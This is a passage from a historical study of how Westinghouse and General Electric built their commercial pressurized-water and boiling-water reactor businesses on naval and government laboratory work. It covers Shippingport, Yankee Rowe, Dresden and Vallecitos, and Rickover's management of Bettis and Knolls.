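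Westinghouse also brought commercial experience into its naval work. William Ellis had worked in the company's commercial power division before he joined the carrier project at Bettis. In 1953 Weaver chose him to coordinate the early work on Shippingport, where knowledge of ordinary power stations was useful. Simpson and Rengel were also experienced Westinghouse employees before they learned about reactors. The company's engineers learned reactor work on the naval contracts, and some of them later took that knowledge back to the commercial side.

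Simpson and Rengel transferred in 1959, when the plant at Rowe was already under construction, so they could not have won that order for the commercial group or drawn up the original design. Their influence came in the 1960s, when Westinghouse was selling larger reactors, and more of them. Simpson ran the company's electric utility business for much of that decade. According to the American Nuclear Society, he was president of Westinghouse's power systems company from 1969 to 1977.

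Simpson argued in his memoir that government laboratories gave Westinghouse an opportunity to maintain and develop nuclear expertise within the company as some projects grew and others declined. A vendor with only a handful of commercial orders could not have kept so many reactor engineers busy.

### Pumps, turbines and fuel

Shippingport also used factories and skills that Westinghouse already had. The company magazine, Westinghouse Engineer, published a special issue on the station in which the chairman, Gwilym Price, gave Bettis the main credit but added that many other divisions had contributed "know-how, counsel, and components".

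The public reactor project brought Westinghouse an ordinary sale of one of its oldest products, the turbine generator. Westinghouse built it at its South Philadelphia works, and Duquesne Light paid for this part of the station. It could produce up to 100 megawatts, well above the output of the first core. The turbine had to be somewhat larger because the steam pressure was lower than in most new power stations, but the design was otherwise conventional.

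The coolant pumps required newer skills. Westinghouse had developed leakproof canned pumps for the submarine, and Rickover's group found that it needed the company to make the much larger ones for Shippingport. Commercial reactors could use the same kind of pump, so the transfer from naval work was fairly direct.

The fuel business depended on both private investment and public orders. In the mid-1950s Bettis could no longer make all the cores the Navy needed. It still made the first core of each type, but the Commission bought later ones from private manufacturers. Rickover insisted that manufacturers bid competitively at fixed prices and build their factories without government money. His group estimated that a manufacturer would need at least 60 trained people and 15,000 square feet of production space.

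Between 1951 and 1966, the atomic fuel department at Westinghouse made 20 of the 171 Bettis-designed cores, including three of the five for Shippingport. Babcock & Wilcox made 47, and the United Nuclear Corporation and its predecessor made 48. Westinghouse gained experience and revenue from this work, but Rickover's group wanted several suppliers, partly so that the country would have enough manufacturing capacity for the power reactors it expected in the 1960s.

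Suppliers of valves, steam generators and other equipment also had to learn new standards. By the end of 1958, a Westinghouse department that bought equipment for the Navy had orders with 400 suppliers. Its engineers sometimes spent months in a supplier's factory, explaining specifications and checking welds. *Nuclear Power Needs Leadership, but Not from the Military*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, credits Shippingport with creating the industrial supply chain for light-water reactors. Any reactor vendor could buy from these suppliers, but Westinghouse already knew which ones could do the work.

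Some of the design methods were public as well. The Online Books Page's catalog *More about Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory* lists computer programs that the Department of Commerce sold in 1960. One of them, for an IBM 704, calculated in three dimensions how the fuel in a core ran down and where it produced heat. A competitor could obtain the program more easily than it could hire engineers who had compared such calculations with the behavior of a working reactor.

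### The Yankee order

Westinghouse sold its first large commercial reactor to a group of New England utilities. Representatives of the region's main electric companies met to plan a nuclear station the day after Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Ten utilities became the owners of a new company, Yankee Atomic Electric, which would build the station and sell them its electricity. They chose a fairly remote site on the Deerfield River at Rowe, beside an existing hydroelectric station (ANS Nuclear Cafe, *A Yankee Success Story in Pictures*, 2017).

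The partners chose a pressurized-water reactor because they wanted to build soon, according to What is Nuclear's *The Yankee Rowe Story* (2024). The type had succeeded in submarines, and the government was building one at Shippingport. The partners hired two of the main companies from that project. Westinghouse would provide the reactor, and Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, would design and build the station as a whole. Stone & Webster had been Shippingport's architect-engineer since April 1954.

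Westinghouse signed its contract with Yankee in 1956, at least a year before Shippingport produced electricity. Yankee's owners could judge the company by its submarine work and the design of the unfinished station, but it had no record of running a reactor for a utility. *Civilian Power Reactor Program*, a Commission status report on the pressurized-water type, covers operating experience from the naval plants, a small Army reactor and Shippingport, all of which the government had paid for.

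Westinghouse used Shippingport to promote its wider business. The November 1955 issue of Westinghouse Engineer contained an article on the reactor's design, and its cover showed a turbine generator, a transformer, circuit breakers and transmission lines, all equipment that utilities already bought from the company. In 1958 a full-size replica of Shippingport's pressure vessel dominated the American exhibit at an international conference in Geneva. Hewlett and Duncan say that the public came to associate Shippingport inseparably with Rickover, Westinghouse and Duquesne.

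The company has continued to benefit from this association. In *60th Anniversary of Shippingport Groundbreaking* (2014), Westinghouse executive Marano called the station the world's first commercial nuclear reactor and stressed that the company had designed it. Calder Hall was earlier, however, and the Commission owned Shippingport's reactor. Still, a utility choosing a supplier would have cared more about who had done the engineering than about which station came first or who owned the reactor.

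### Who paid for Yankee

Yankee was part of the Commission's Power Reactor Demonstration Program. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) describes the program as an attempt to create a market by bringing together successful experimental designs, reactor manufacturers and utilities. The Commission contributed $5 million for research and development and waived its fuel charges for five years. The owners paid for construction and any further research and development.

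The government contributed $5 million toward research for the Rowe reactor, which the utilities owned, whereas Duquesne had contributed $5 million toward the government-owned reactor at Shippingport. The fuel waiver raised the government's subsidy at Rowe above that amount, but Yankee's owners still accepted much more of the financial risk than Duquesne had.

The first estimate of Yankee's cost was about $35 million, and it rose above $40 million after detailed design. *Time* later described Yankee as a $57 million plant. The final cost was about 23 percent below what ANS Nuclear Cafe calls the "original higher estimate". The plant was probably well managed, but the size of the saving depends on which estimate is the baseline.

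The Commission issued a provisional construction permit in November 1957, and heavy work on the site began the following April. The reactor started up in August 1960, ahead of schedule. By the beginning of 1961 the plant was supplying electricity under a temporary limit of 110 megawatts, and it reached its full rated power in June.

Shippingport had run late and over budget. Yankee may have gone better partly because Westinghouse and Stone & Webster had already built one such station. It also helped that Westinghouse concentrated on the reactor and its steam supply while an experienced construction firm handled the rest. This division of work avoided the arrangement that the 1957 review of Shippingport had criticized.

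### What Westinghouse kept and what it changed

Yankee had the same basic arrangement as Shippingport, with several cooling circuits and canned pumps. The core, the containment and the scale were different.

| Feature | Shippingport | Yankee |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the reactor | Atomic Energy Commission | Yankee Atomic Electric |
| Heat output, original design | 225 megawatts | 480 megawatts |
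| Net electricity, original design | 60 megawatts | 134 megawatts |
| Fuel | Highly enriched seed, natural-uranium blanket | Slightly enriched uranium dioxide |
| Steam generators | Four, of two kinds | Four |
| Weight of pressure vessel | 264 tons | 175 tons |
| Containment | Connected steel vessels, mostly underground | One steel sphere, 125 feet across |

Yankee was designed to produce more than twice as much heat as Shippingport's first core, yet its pressure vessel was a third lighter. Yankee's simpler core probably explains part of the difference, because it produced power more evenly and so needed less space for a given output. Yankee's owners later raised its output to about 185 megawatts of electricity.

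Westinghouse continued to change the design as it learned from Yankee. Rengel described some of the problems in 1965. Refueling Yankee took almost five days of work because operators had to lift out the control-rod shafts, instruments, guide tubes, vessel head and upper support plate before they could reach the fuel. In a reactor for SELNI, an Italian utility, Westinghouse arranged these parts so that operators needed only two lifts. At Yankee, the company had brazed the fuel rods to spacers, which made a rigid bundle. In newer fuel it used spring clips, which held the rods in place but let them expand as they heated up, so that they would not bend.

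Yankee was also the first plant to test chemical shim, a new method of reactor control. A fresh core contains extra fuel so that it can run for a long time, and something must absorb the surplus neutrons at first. Shippingport and the early submarines used control rods for this. Yankee's operators experimented with dissolving boric acid, which absorbs neutrons, in the cooling water. They could reduce its concentration gradually as the fuel ran down and save the rods for rapid changes and emergency shutdowns. Because the acid spread evenly through the core, it improved the distribution of power and the use of fuel.

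The commercial group had to investigate how such water affected other materials. The Online Books Page's catalog page *More about Westinghouse Electric Corporation. Atomic Power Department* lists a 1960 report, prepared with Yankee Atomic and the Commission, on how a silver-indium-cadmium alloy corrodes in hot water containing boron. The alloy absorbs neutrons and can be used in control rods. Shippingport had used hafnium for its rods.

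The Commission sponsored extensive research by Westinghouse on chemical shim before Yankee adopted it. It also paid the company to develop a new kind of control rod. Earlier reactors had large cross-shaped rods that moved between the fuel assemblies. Westinghouse replaced each one with a cluster of thin rods that slid into tubes inside an assembly. The new rods were cheaper, spread the power more evenly and allowed a shorter pressure vessel, by as much as seven feet for a 500-megawatt plant.

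Neither improvement came directly from a submarine. Westinghouse had moved beyond the naval design, but it still developed both partly with public money, which now came through the Commission's civilian work.

Yankee ran until October 1991, when its owners shut it down over concerns that radiation had made the steel of the pressure vessel brittle. The manufacturer had kept less detailed records of the vessel's materials than manufacturers of later plants did, so the owners could not easily show that the vessel was still safe. In February 1992 they decided not to restart the plant.

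### More orders and foreign licenses

Yankee was one of several civilian projects at Westinghouse in the late 1950s. A review of the company's 1958 work in Westinghouse Engineer (1959) also listed a Belgian reactor, a reactor for utilities in Virginia and the Carolinas, and an aqueous homogeneous reactor, in which the fuel is mixed with water. The Carolinas-Virginia design used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Westinghouse was therefore willing to try reactor types that the Navy did not use, though it went on to sell the pressurized-water type in quantity.

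The Belgian order was for a small 11-megawatt reactor, originally meant to power the Brussels World's Fair of 1958. The Belgians built it in the countryside because of objections to a reactor in the city. The Italian plant for SELNI was much larger. In the United States, Westinghouse won orders in the early 1960s for San Onofre in California and for Connecticut Yankee, owned by a group of New England utilities.

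Westinghouse also licensed its technology to foreign manufacturers, which could build pressurized-water reactors themselves in return for royalties. Arnold lists five licensees: Mitsubishi in Japan, Siemens in Germany, Schneider in France, Fiat in Italy and ACEC in Belgium. These companies already had factories and customers in their own countries. Licensing let Westinghouse earn money in markets where governments preferred a domestic supplier.

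The French license had the largest effect. In 1958 Schneider, Westinghouse and others founded Framatome to build Westinghouse-type reactors. Westinghouse later held 45 percent of the company. When France was planning its large nuclear program in the 1970s, some officials wanted a French design, and many others wanted to divide the orders between the Westinghouse and General Electric types. According to Arnold, nobody in France wanted Westinghouse to keep its share of Framatome or to collect a billion dollars in royalties. Simpson led the negotiations for Westinghouse. France chose pressurized-water reactors for the entire program, and Westinghouse gave up its ownership but kept the royalties. Framatome eventually built more than 50 of these reactors.

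Arnold credits Simpson with overseeing the sale of 53 large plants in the United States and 42 abroad between 1962 and his retirement in 1977. Foreign licensees sold another 83, nearly as many as Westinghouse itself, and paid it royalties until 1992. Customers later cancelled some of these orders. Still, knowledge that began in a government laboratory also earned Westinghouse money from plants it did not build.

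### The naval contribution and the company's own

A reactor program study from NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, calls the American commercial light-water reactor "largely an outgrowth" of the Navy's submarine program. That is a fair description of Westinghouse's technology. The company had never built a reactor before 1948. The Navy's work gave it a reactor type to sell, engineers who understood it, and a record of success that utilities could examine before ordering.

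Westinghouse would have struggled to pay for this experience itself. The national effort to build the *Nautilus* cost about $200 million, equal to a tenth of the company's sales in 1957. Managers who had objected even to the Bettis contract would have been unlikely to approve a comparable private program for a market that the law did not yet allow.

Westinghouse's existing business also gave it commercial resources that a government laboratory lacked, however good the laboratory's reactor. The company could supply the turbine and electrical equipment as well as the reactor, and utilities had bought from it for decades. It could afford to build fuel factories and a testing reactor before there were many orders, and to accept losses while it waited for the market to grow.

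Arnold does not give a budget for the early commercial group, so an exact comparison of public and private spending is impossible, but the sequence of events is clearer. Public money paid for the first reactors and the engineers' training. Westinghouse then built a sales organization and factories, while Yankee's owners paid for most of the first large commercial plant. After that, the Commission's civilian funds helped the company improve the design.

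Westinghouse's turbine business alone cannot explain why the company chose pressurized-water reactors. General Electric sold the same kinds of equipment to the same utilities and also ran a naval reactor laboratory, yet it built its commercial business on a boiling-water reactor.

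## General Electric, Knolls and the boiling-water reactor

The boiling-water reactor that General Electric sold to utilities came mainly from experiments at Argonne. The company's naval laboratory, Knolls, designed a sodium-cooled reactor, first for civilian power and then for a submarine. The naval program also contributed materials and fuel technology to the boiling-water reactor, most of it from Bettis.

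### Early aims at Knolls

General Electric was interested in both ships and power stations before Knolls existed. In May 1946 a group led by Cramer LaPierre in the company's general engineering laboratory proposed to study a nuclear-powered destroyer for the Navy. In August the Army, which still ran the Manhattan Project, approved a contract for a paper design of a reactor cooled by liquid metal.

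General Electric was less eager to run Hanford, which it took on as part of the deal that gave it Knolls. According to *Atomic Power for Peace* (1955), a special issue of General Electric's technical magazine, the company declined at first and accepted in September 1946, after the government asked again. In the magazine's account, Knolls was to develop power reactors, but technical help for Hanford had the highest priority.

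Knolls chose a power-breeder as its first reactor, which would generate electricity while making plutonium for fuel. The reactor would use sodium as a coolant and neutrons of intermediate speed, faster than those in a water-cooled reactor but slower than those in other breeder designs. Uranium was scarce in the late 1940s, so a reactor that made its own fuel had a clear appeal for a new power industry.

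By 1948 Vice Admiral Earle Mills, the head of the Bureau of Ships, wanted Knolls to design a submarine reactor as well as its breeder. Harry Winne, General Electric's vice president for engineering, told the Commission on 3 June that the company did not have enough people for both. General Electric would give priority to either one, but he considered the breeder more flexible and therefore more valuable. He also warned that a switch would damage morale at Knolls, where the scientists saw the breeder as a way to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. Hewlett and Duncan report a further concern that he did not raise formally. A submarine reactor might be too novel for the breeder's chosen site at West Milton, near Schenectady, which could leave Knolls with no experimental reactor.

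Mills replied that the two reactors had enough in common for the company to develop both with little extra effort. The Commission disagreed. On 23 July 1948 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, urged Winne to shift as much of the naval work at Schenectady as possible to the breeder. At this stage the civilian project was taking people away from the naval one.

The two sides also had different ideas about how to develop a reactor. In April 1949 a small group at Knolls compared several reactor designs for a submarine. One plan was to build an experimental plant in a surface ship, run its machinery on an ordinary boiler, and install the reactor later. The group expected the work to take almost a decade and cost $54 million. The study dismayed Rickover, who was then drawing up a much faster schedule with Westinghouse.

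### The breeder's cancellation

The breeder had technical problems before the Navy took over its staff. For each atom of fuel consumed, a breeder needs one neutron to continue the chain reaction and at least one more to make a replacement atom of plutonium. When neutrons move at intermediate speeds, fuel atoms absorb too many of them without splitting, so too few remain for breeding. Hewlett and Duncan write that the original assumptions were based on fragmentary data and proved wrong. By early 1949 the company's leaders knew that their reactor had little chance of breeding, though they still hoped to learn from it.

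The Commission continued the project for another year because it depended on General Electric at Hanford and its advisers feared that one more reversal would harm the whole reactor program. It asked for a new feasibility report, with firm cost estimates, by 15 February 1950. The company met the deadline with a summary that lacked the details needed for a reliable judgment. Kenneth Kingdon, the technical director of Knolls, also could not assure Rickover that the reactor would serve as a prototype for a ship. On 17 March Wilson decided not to authorize construction.

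Touran's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (2020) attributes the change of mission to the difficulty of the breeder and growing tension with the Soviet Union. Hewlett and Duncan give the threat to plutonium production as the main reason for dropping the breeder. Both explanations are plausible, since the Commission wanted General Electric's limited staff to work on military projects, and the breeder was the easiest project to give up because it could not breed. The Navy benefited from the cancellation but was not its main cause. Some power industry leaders and Joint Committee members were unhappy because they had seen the breeder as the best hope for an American power reactor in the 1950s.

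On 12 April the Commission accepted Winne's proposal to move the breeder's staff to work on a sodium-cooled submarine reactor, with a prototype at West Milton. Much of the earlier research applied to the new reactor, which later powered the *Seawolf*. Technology at Knolls therefore passed from a civilian project to a submarine, the opposite of the direction usually described.

General Electric's commercial interests still competed with the Navy's. Rickover suggested that Knolls make more use of engineers from other parts of the company. William Milton, the laboratory's new general manager, answered that General Electric had to make a profit and that the submarine reactor was a nonprofit venture. General Electric had less reason than Westinghouse to accept a small return because its position at Hanford was secure.

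The West Milton prototype gave General Electric some publicity for civilian power. On 18 July 1955 surplus energy from it drove one of the company's turbine generators, and the electricity went to nearby homes, farms and factories. In an advertisement, the company called this America's first commercial generation of nuclear electricity. On 22 July it signed a contract for a large civilian power station with a completely different kind of reactor.

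### Doubts about boiling

The main worry about the boiling-water reactor was how steam bubbles would affect the chain reaction. Steam is far less dense than water and slows fewer neutrons, so bubbles weaken the reaction. This provides some protection, because if the power rises, the water boils harder and the extra steam brings the power down again.

The correction takes time, however, because heat has to pass from the fuel to the water. If the correction came too late, the power could drop too far, the bubbles would shrink, and the power would then climb too high. Engineers feared that these swings might grow larger with each cycle, a problem they called divergent instability. M. C. Leverett, an engineering manager in the company's aircraft reactor department, wrote in the General Electric magazine that specialists had discussed boiling reactors for years and rejected them for this reason.

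In 1953 Oak Ridge ran a short series of experiments and found no growing swings in power over a limited range of conditions. Argonne then built the first of its BORAX reactors, short for "boiling reactor experiment", in a hole in the ground in Idaho. The operators deliberately made its power run away by suddenly pulling out control rods. The water boiled violently, steam drove much of it out of the core, and the reaction stopped without damaging the fuel. In other tests the reactor boiled steadily and made steam much like an ordinary boiler.

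These results disproved the general objection to boiling but did not show that every boiling reactor would be stable. Touran notes that after some large disturbances the power of the first BORAX reactor "chugged", rising and falling about once a second. Argonne built a larger version to check stability at higher power. It later added a turbine, renamed the reactor BORAX-III, and used it to supply the town of Arco, Idaho, for an hour.

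Boiling had protected the reactor in the BORAX tests that Leverett described, but it could not protect against every sudden increase in power. This more serious limit became clear on 3 January 1961 in an accident in Idaho at SL-1, a small boiling-water reactor that Argonne had designed for the Army. A worker who needed to lift the central control rod about 4 inches pulled it up about 20 inches. The power rose so fast that fuel vaporized before the water had time to boil and stop the reaction, and the explosion killed all three men on top of the reactor.

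A commercial station also raised questions that BORAX could not settle. Steam from the core would carry some radioactivity into the turbine, and impurities in the water might corrode the equipment or build up in it. Argonne therefore built a complete 5-megawatt plant, the Experimental Boiling Water Reactor, at its own site. The estimate for research and construction was $17 million.

### Untermyer and the dual-cycle design

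A group of utilities chose the boiling-water reactor before General Electric agreed to build them a station. In 1953 Commonwealth Edison of Chicago, three other power companies and the engineering firm Bechtel began to study reactors under an agreement with the Commission. They wanted a type whose later models could compete with ordinary power stations, and concluded that the boiling-water design suited that aim best. General Electric then joined them in a design study and cost estimate.

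The company's designer was Samuel Untermyer, who had worked at the Commission's Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories and had been part of General Electric's atomic power study since 1954. *Vallecitos Boiling Water Reactor*, a landmark page from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, credits him with much of the conceptual research on boiling-water reactors at Argonne, including work on the BORAX tests. General Electric therefore acquired its reactor partly by hiring one of the people who had developed it.

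Untermyer's main addition was a dual cycle, which addressed the tendency of a simple boiling reactor to lose power when demand rises. When customers use more electricity, the turbine draws more steam and the pressure in the reactor falls. Some of the water in the core then flashes into steam, which weakens the reaction.

In the dual-cycle design, half the heat left the reactor as steam at 600 pounds per square inch and went straight to the turbine. The other half left as hot water and flowed into tanks at lower pressure, where part of it turned into steam at 350 pounds per square inch. This steam entered a later stage of the turbine, and the remaining water cooled and returned to the core. When demand rose, the turbine first took more steam from the tanks. More cool water then flowed back to the reactor, which reduced the amount of steam in the core and so increased the power.

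The plant would convert 26 percent of its heat into electricity, compared with 33 to 38 percent in a good conventional station. Shippingport was about as efficient as the plant but needed more than three times the pressure.

### The Dresden contract

Commonwealth Edison submitted the proposal to the Commission on 31 March 1955 and signed a contract with General Electric on 22 July. The price was $45 million for a 180-megawatt station called Dresden, 47 miles southwest of Chicago. The Commission approved the plans on 8 August. A conventional station of the same size would have cost about $30 million, and the companies divided the cost of the nuclear one as follows:

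- Commonwealth Edison would invest $30 million, as much as it would have spent on a conventional station, and would own and operate the plant.
- The Nuclear Power Group, which by then consisted of seven utilities, including Commonwealth Edison, and Bechtel, would contribute $15 million over five years in return for technical information and training.
- General Electric would cover costs above $45 million, and it already expected to exceed that figure.

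The companies estimated that Dresden's electricity would cost about 10 mills per kilowatt-hour, compared with 7.5 mills from a modern conventional plant. The estimate may have been optimistic, but Dresden was meant to come much closer to commercial prices than Shippingport, whose electricity cost about 64 mills.

Bruce Prentice, who had managed the company's atomic power study, wrote that nobody had asked the government to spend a cent on Dresden. That was true of the construction budget, whereas Yankee received federal support. But Dresden's design relied on publicly funded experiments at Argonne, and the government would still own the uranium in the reactor.

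General Electric took the only open-ended financial risk in the agreement. Francis McCune, the vice president in charge of its nuclear work, told a congressional committee in 1956 that the company would "lose considerable sums" on Dresden without substantial later orders. When the company signed, the licensing rules were unsettled, the Commission had only begun to release secret information, and nobody knew who would pay for the damage from a serious accident. McCune said the company had acted for its shareholders' long-term interests, private enterprise and the nation.

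The company's forecasts help explain why it thought the loss worthwhile. Prentice expected nuclear plants to make up 14 percent of new generating stations in 1970 and 65 percent in 1980. If he was right, a vendor with a working reactor in the early 1960s would be well placed.

### The Vallecitos reactor

A 180-megawatt station was a large step up from Argonne's 5-megawatt plant, so General Electric built a test reactor with its own money at Vallecitos, near Pleasanton, California. Bechtel was the engineering contractor, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a member of the Nuclear Power Group, also took part. The 1,600-acre site had a laboratory for handling radioactive materials and a building where physicists could test arrangements of fuel.

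Vallecitos was about the same size as Argonne's plant, and Senator Clinton Anderson pressed McCune on what the company would learn from it that Argonne would not. Vallecitos differed in using the dual cycle and running at 1,000 pounds per square inch, compared with about 600 at Argonne's plant. It also let General Electric train its own staff before they had to start up Dresden, which would have been harder to do at a government laboratory.

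Vallecitos started its chain reaction in August 1957 and began supplying the local grid in October, two months before Shippingport. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Friday Nuclear Matinee* (2013) describes Vallecitos as the first privately financed nuclear plant to provide the public with meaningful amounts of electricity. The plant held the Commission's Power Reactor License No. 1.

Dresden first produced power in April 1960, four months before the Yankee reactor started up. Dresden's rated output later reached 207 megawatts, and according to Touran it operated well.

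### The commercial department

General Electric created its Atomic Power Equipment Department in March 1955 to develop and sell civilian reactors. The department belonged to the same division as Hanford, Knolls and an Ohio operation developing a nuclear aircraft engine, all three of which worked for the government. Prentice's design group was in Schenectady in 1955, close to Knolls. By 1960 the department had offices in San Jose, California, near Vallecitos.

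The department drew on several parts of the company and on Argonne, the public laboratory from which Untermyer brought the central idea. Prentice had been with General Electric for 24 years. The turbine, motor and instrument businesses worked on Dresden, and a department that made hard metal alloys helped develop the fuel. These details show where some of the expertise came from, but not how many engineers moved to San Jose from Knolls or Hanford.

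General Electric could certainly transfer people from its government work to its commercial work. While it was designing Dresden, it had 2,250 scientists and engineers in its four nuclear departments, and McCune managed all four. But the person most closely associated with Dresden's design had come from Argonne, whereas two former Shippingport managers came to run Westinghouse's commercial business.

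The San Jose department also did government work. It prepared the *300 KWe Capsule Nuclear Power Plant Study* (1960), a report on a very small power plant for the Army, under a Commission contract. Public money therefore continued to support some of General Electric's reactor engineers after they had joined the commercial side.

### What came from the naval program

The clearest naval contribution to Dresden was in its materials. The 1955 design used slightly enriched uranium dioxide rods, with zirconium channels to guide water past them. Bettis was already working with both materials for Shippingport. Touran writes that developers of boiling-water reactors could mostly use the fuel and materials work already done for pressurized-water reactors. Much of that work came from Bettis, so General Electric benefited from research at the naval laboratory that its competitor Westinghouse managed.

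The origin of Dresden's water chemistry is harder to trace. Water in a boiling reactor has to be very clean, because droplets in the steam can carry radioactive particles to the turbine. Dresden's designers planned to pass part of the water continuously through a filter and a demineralizer, which removes dissolved impurities. They could have drawn on the purification systems that naval engineers developed for the *Nautilus* plant, General Electric's experience with water-cooled reactors at Hanford, or Argonne's studies of water quality in its experimental plant. Knolls specialized in purifying sodium so that it would not corrode the pipes, which was no help in a water-cooled reactor.

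Hanford, Knolls and the aircraft project also gave General Electric years of experience with the Commission as a customer, which probably helped once the same agency became its regulator. But only part of this experience was naval, and Hanford alone would have provided much of it.

General Electric traced its reactors to Argonne. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Friday Matinee Special Feature*, the company counted Dresden and Vallecitos as its first generation of plants, together with Argonne's experimental plant and the BORAX and SPERT test reactors in Idaho, but did not include any naval reactors.

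Knolls also designed pressurized-water reactors for the Navy. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory credits it with the two reactors that powered a submarine around the world in 83 days. General Electric therefore had engineers who knew the type of reactor Westinghouse was selling, but it chose to sell boiling-water reactors to utilities.

Both companies relied on public research. Westinghouse sold a reactor closely related to the one it had designed for the government, while General Electric sold a different type that Argonne, a public laboratory, had tested. Argonne had also contributed to the Westinghouse design. Westinghouse could point to reactors that had already run in submarines. General Electric had no comparable record with boiling water, so to win its first large order it paid for a test reactor at Vallecitos and accepted a likely loss at Dresden.

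## How Naval Reactors kept the laboratories working for the Navy

Rickover kept Bettis on Navy work mainly by making it depend on his office more than on Westinghouse. The laboratory had its own management within the company, he approved its senior technical appointments, and his staff in Washington settled the main features of its designs. General Electric resisted the same controls at Knolls for years. These controls gave him little power over engineers at either laboratory who wanted to move to their company's commercial business.

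Most of the evidence comes from two official histories. Rickover suggested that *Nuclear Navy* be written and opened his files to Hewlett and Duncan, who wrote it, but he saw the manuscript only after they had finished. They describe working practice in detail but only summarize the contracts. Their account suggests that Rickover usually introduced controls to get reliable reactors on time, and that these controls often had the side effect of separating the laboratories from their parent companies.

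### One customer

Westinghouse created Bettis for the submarine reactor and gave it no commercial work. This protected the project, because a laboratory with several assignments could put the Navy's work last. In October 1949, for example, Hafstad understood that the submarine reactor was Argonne's lowest priority.

Under an agreement of April 1950, Rickover directed only the submarine reactor at Knolls, while another branch of the Commission directed the laboratory's general program. The two branches had to agree on how to divide the staff, and Hafstad would settle any dispute. Five years later General Electric still had not agreed to devote Knolls entirely to naval reactors. The company believed Rickover was trying to replace a varied and talented research team with engineering specialists. It was nearly 1960 before naval reactors took up almost all the work at Knolls.

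The largest exceptions to Navy work at Bettis came from Rickover himself. Shippingport was a civilian project, and in 1955 it overshadowed the laboratory's other work. Duncan reports that Bettis set up another group in July 1962 to study a large power reactor for utilities. Westinghouse could therefore learn about power stations from work that Rickover wanted Bettis to do. Bettis has since returned to naval work. According to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory, it now supports aircraft carriers and attack submarines and leads the design of reactor plants for the newest carriers.

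### Separate management and purchasing

The head of Bettis reported to Westinghouse's senior operating vice president, Latham Osborne, and Rickover could appeal over both of them to Price, the company's president. In September 1949, Rickover complained to Osborne that Bettis planned to spend about twice as much on research as on engineering, had no real schedule, and employed many people who disliked evening and weekend meetings. He thought too many of them saw the submarine as just another job.

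The separation of accounts is harder to document. Hewlett and Duncan list accounting and auditing systems among the subjects the Commission and Westinghouse negotiated in 1949, but their summary of the contract mentions no clause on separate books. Westinghouse must have kept the laboratory's expenses separate in some way, since the Commission reimbursed them. The contract also allowed the company 5.1 percent for general and administrative overhead, so Bettis was still helping to pay for the company's central offices. If that rate applied to the whole estimate for the first full year, the allowance came to about $124,000, slightly more than the fee.

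Rickover still dealt with Weaver about staffing at Bettis after Weaver became vice president for atomic power development in 1955, so the separation did not extend to the company's top management.

General Electric had no comparable division at first. In August 1949 the Commission's staff asked the company to put one person in charge of its atomic work. Guy Suits, the vice president for research, answered that an organization should be judged by its results and that Knolls was the best laboratory the Commission had. The company made Knolls independent of its main research laboratory in June 1950. A year later it reorganized Knolls again, leaving engineering and research under separate managers who reported to different vice presidents. It told Rickover only two days in advance. In 1953 the company placed Knolls under McCune, whose job was to develop commercial power reactors, the business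 most likely to compete with the Navy's laboratory for engineers.

In 1956 Westinghouse created a separate department to buy equipment for naval reactor plants. Bettis had grown to more than 2,800 people, and the Navy wanted several submarines of the same type. Rickover feared that buying pumps, valves and steam generators for all of them would distract the laboratory's designers. He also thought the Navy's usual purchasing methods were too slow and too lax. He named the new department the plant apparatus department because he wanted a title that would attract no attention in the Navy. Bettis bought the equipment for the first plant of each type. For later plants, the new department bought everything except the cores.

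The department belonged to Westinghouse, but its manager, William Borden, was an ally of Rickover, who had recommended him to the company in 1953. Borden was a lawyer and former executive director of the Joint Committee. He took only six engineers from Bettis and hired most of the others elsewhere. By the end of 1958 he had about one inspector for every $2 million of equipment on order. General Electric set up a similar department in October 1959.

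This arrangement protected the designers' time, but it also meant that Westinghouse's own employees knew the suppliers, and the company could use that knowledge when it bought parts for commercial reactors.

Reactor cores presented a more direct conflict of interest, because Bettis designed them and Westinghouse's atomic fuel department wanted to manufacture them. Lawton Geiger, the Commission's manager in Pittsburgh, negotiated the contracts with the manufacturers, so Westinghouse did not award them. But Bettis provided technical guidance to all the manufacturers, including Westinghouse's department. The results show no obvious favoritism, since three other companies each made more cores than Westinghouse's department did.

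### Senior appointments and the quarrel with General Electric

Hewlett and Duncan write that Rickover's controls included approving key technical appointments, though they describe this as a practice and quote no contract clause. In September 1949, for example, Weaver made Charles Slack technical director of Bettis with Rickover's approval. Slack was a physicist who had designed X-ray tubes and knew little about reactors. Rickover also influenced lower-level assignments. When Bettis began the standard submarine reactor in 1955, he persuaded the laboratory to staff it initially with people who had worked on the *Nautilus* and its successor.

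Approving an appointment did not give him the right to keep the person, as he found when Simpson left Bettis in 1959.

Rickover's clearest recorded complaint about losing engineers concerned General Electric. From 1953 he and McCune argued about how many engineers the company should recruit for Knolls. In 1955 McCune proposed that General Electric study reactors for surface ships with the ship designers Gibbs & Cox and the Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine. The following April he offered to pay a quarter of the cost if General Electric alone could choose the staff and direct the study.

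Rickover refused those terms. Despite McCune's reassurances, he charged that General Electric was trying to move the best engineers from Knolls to its commercial projects. He argued that a Navy study outside his control would further harm the naval work already under way. The Navy gave the three companies a contract anyway. In July 1957 the companies recommended a gas-cooled reactor, a type that Rickover's office had already rejected. His staff showed that it would not save much weight, but it took them until late 1958 to end the proposal.

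Hewlett and Duncan report the charge but do not name or count the engineers who moved, so their account does not show how much Knolls lost. The charge is plausible because General Electric was then designing Dresden and needed experienced engineers. The Commission's staff had also complained in 1949 that the company sometimes put its own interests ahead of its atomic energy projects.

Since October 2018 a subsidiary of Fluor, an engineering and construction company, has run both laboratories. Unlike Westinghouse and General Electric, Fluor has no long-established power reactor business competing for the laboratories' designers, but it can still use nuclear experience to win other contracts.

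### Design decisions in Washington

Rickover's office had no drawing boards or test equipment. His engineers controlled the designs by setting specifications, reading reports, telephoning the laboratories daily and visiting them about once a week. The engineers had enough technical knowledge to challenge what the laboratories told them. The contractor had to prove that its equipment would work, usually through long testing.

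The pressure itself became a problem at Bettis. By early 1951 much of the work on the submarine prototype was behind schedule. When someone in Washington telephoned about an error, Weaver often immediately met with his senior staff, and the meetings could keep them from their normal work for days. Another call might come before they had dealt with the first. People at Bettis also suspected hidden motives behind the criticism.

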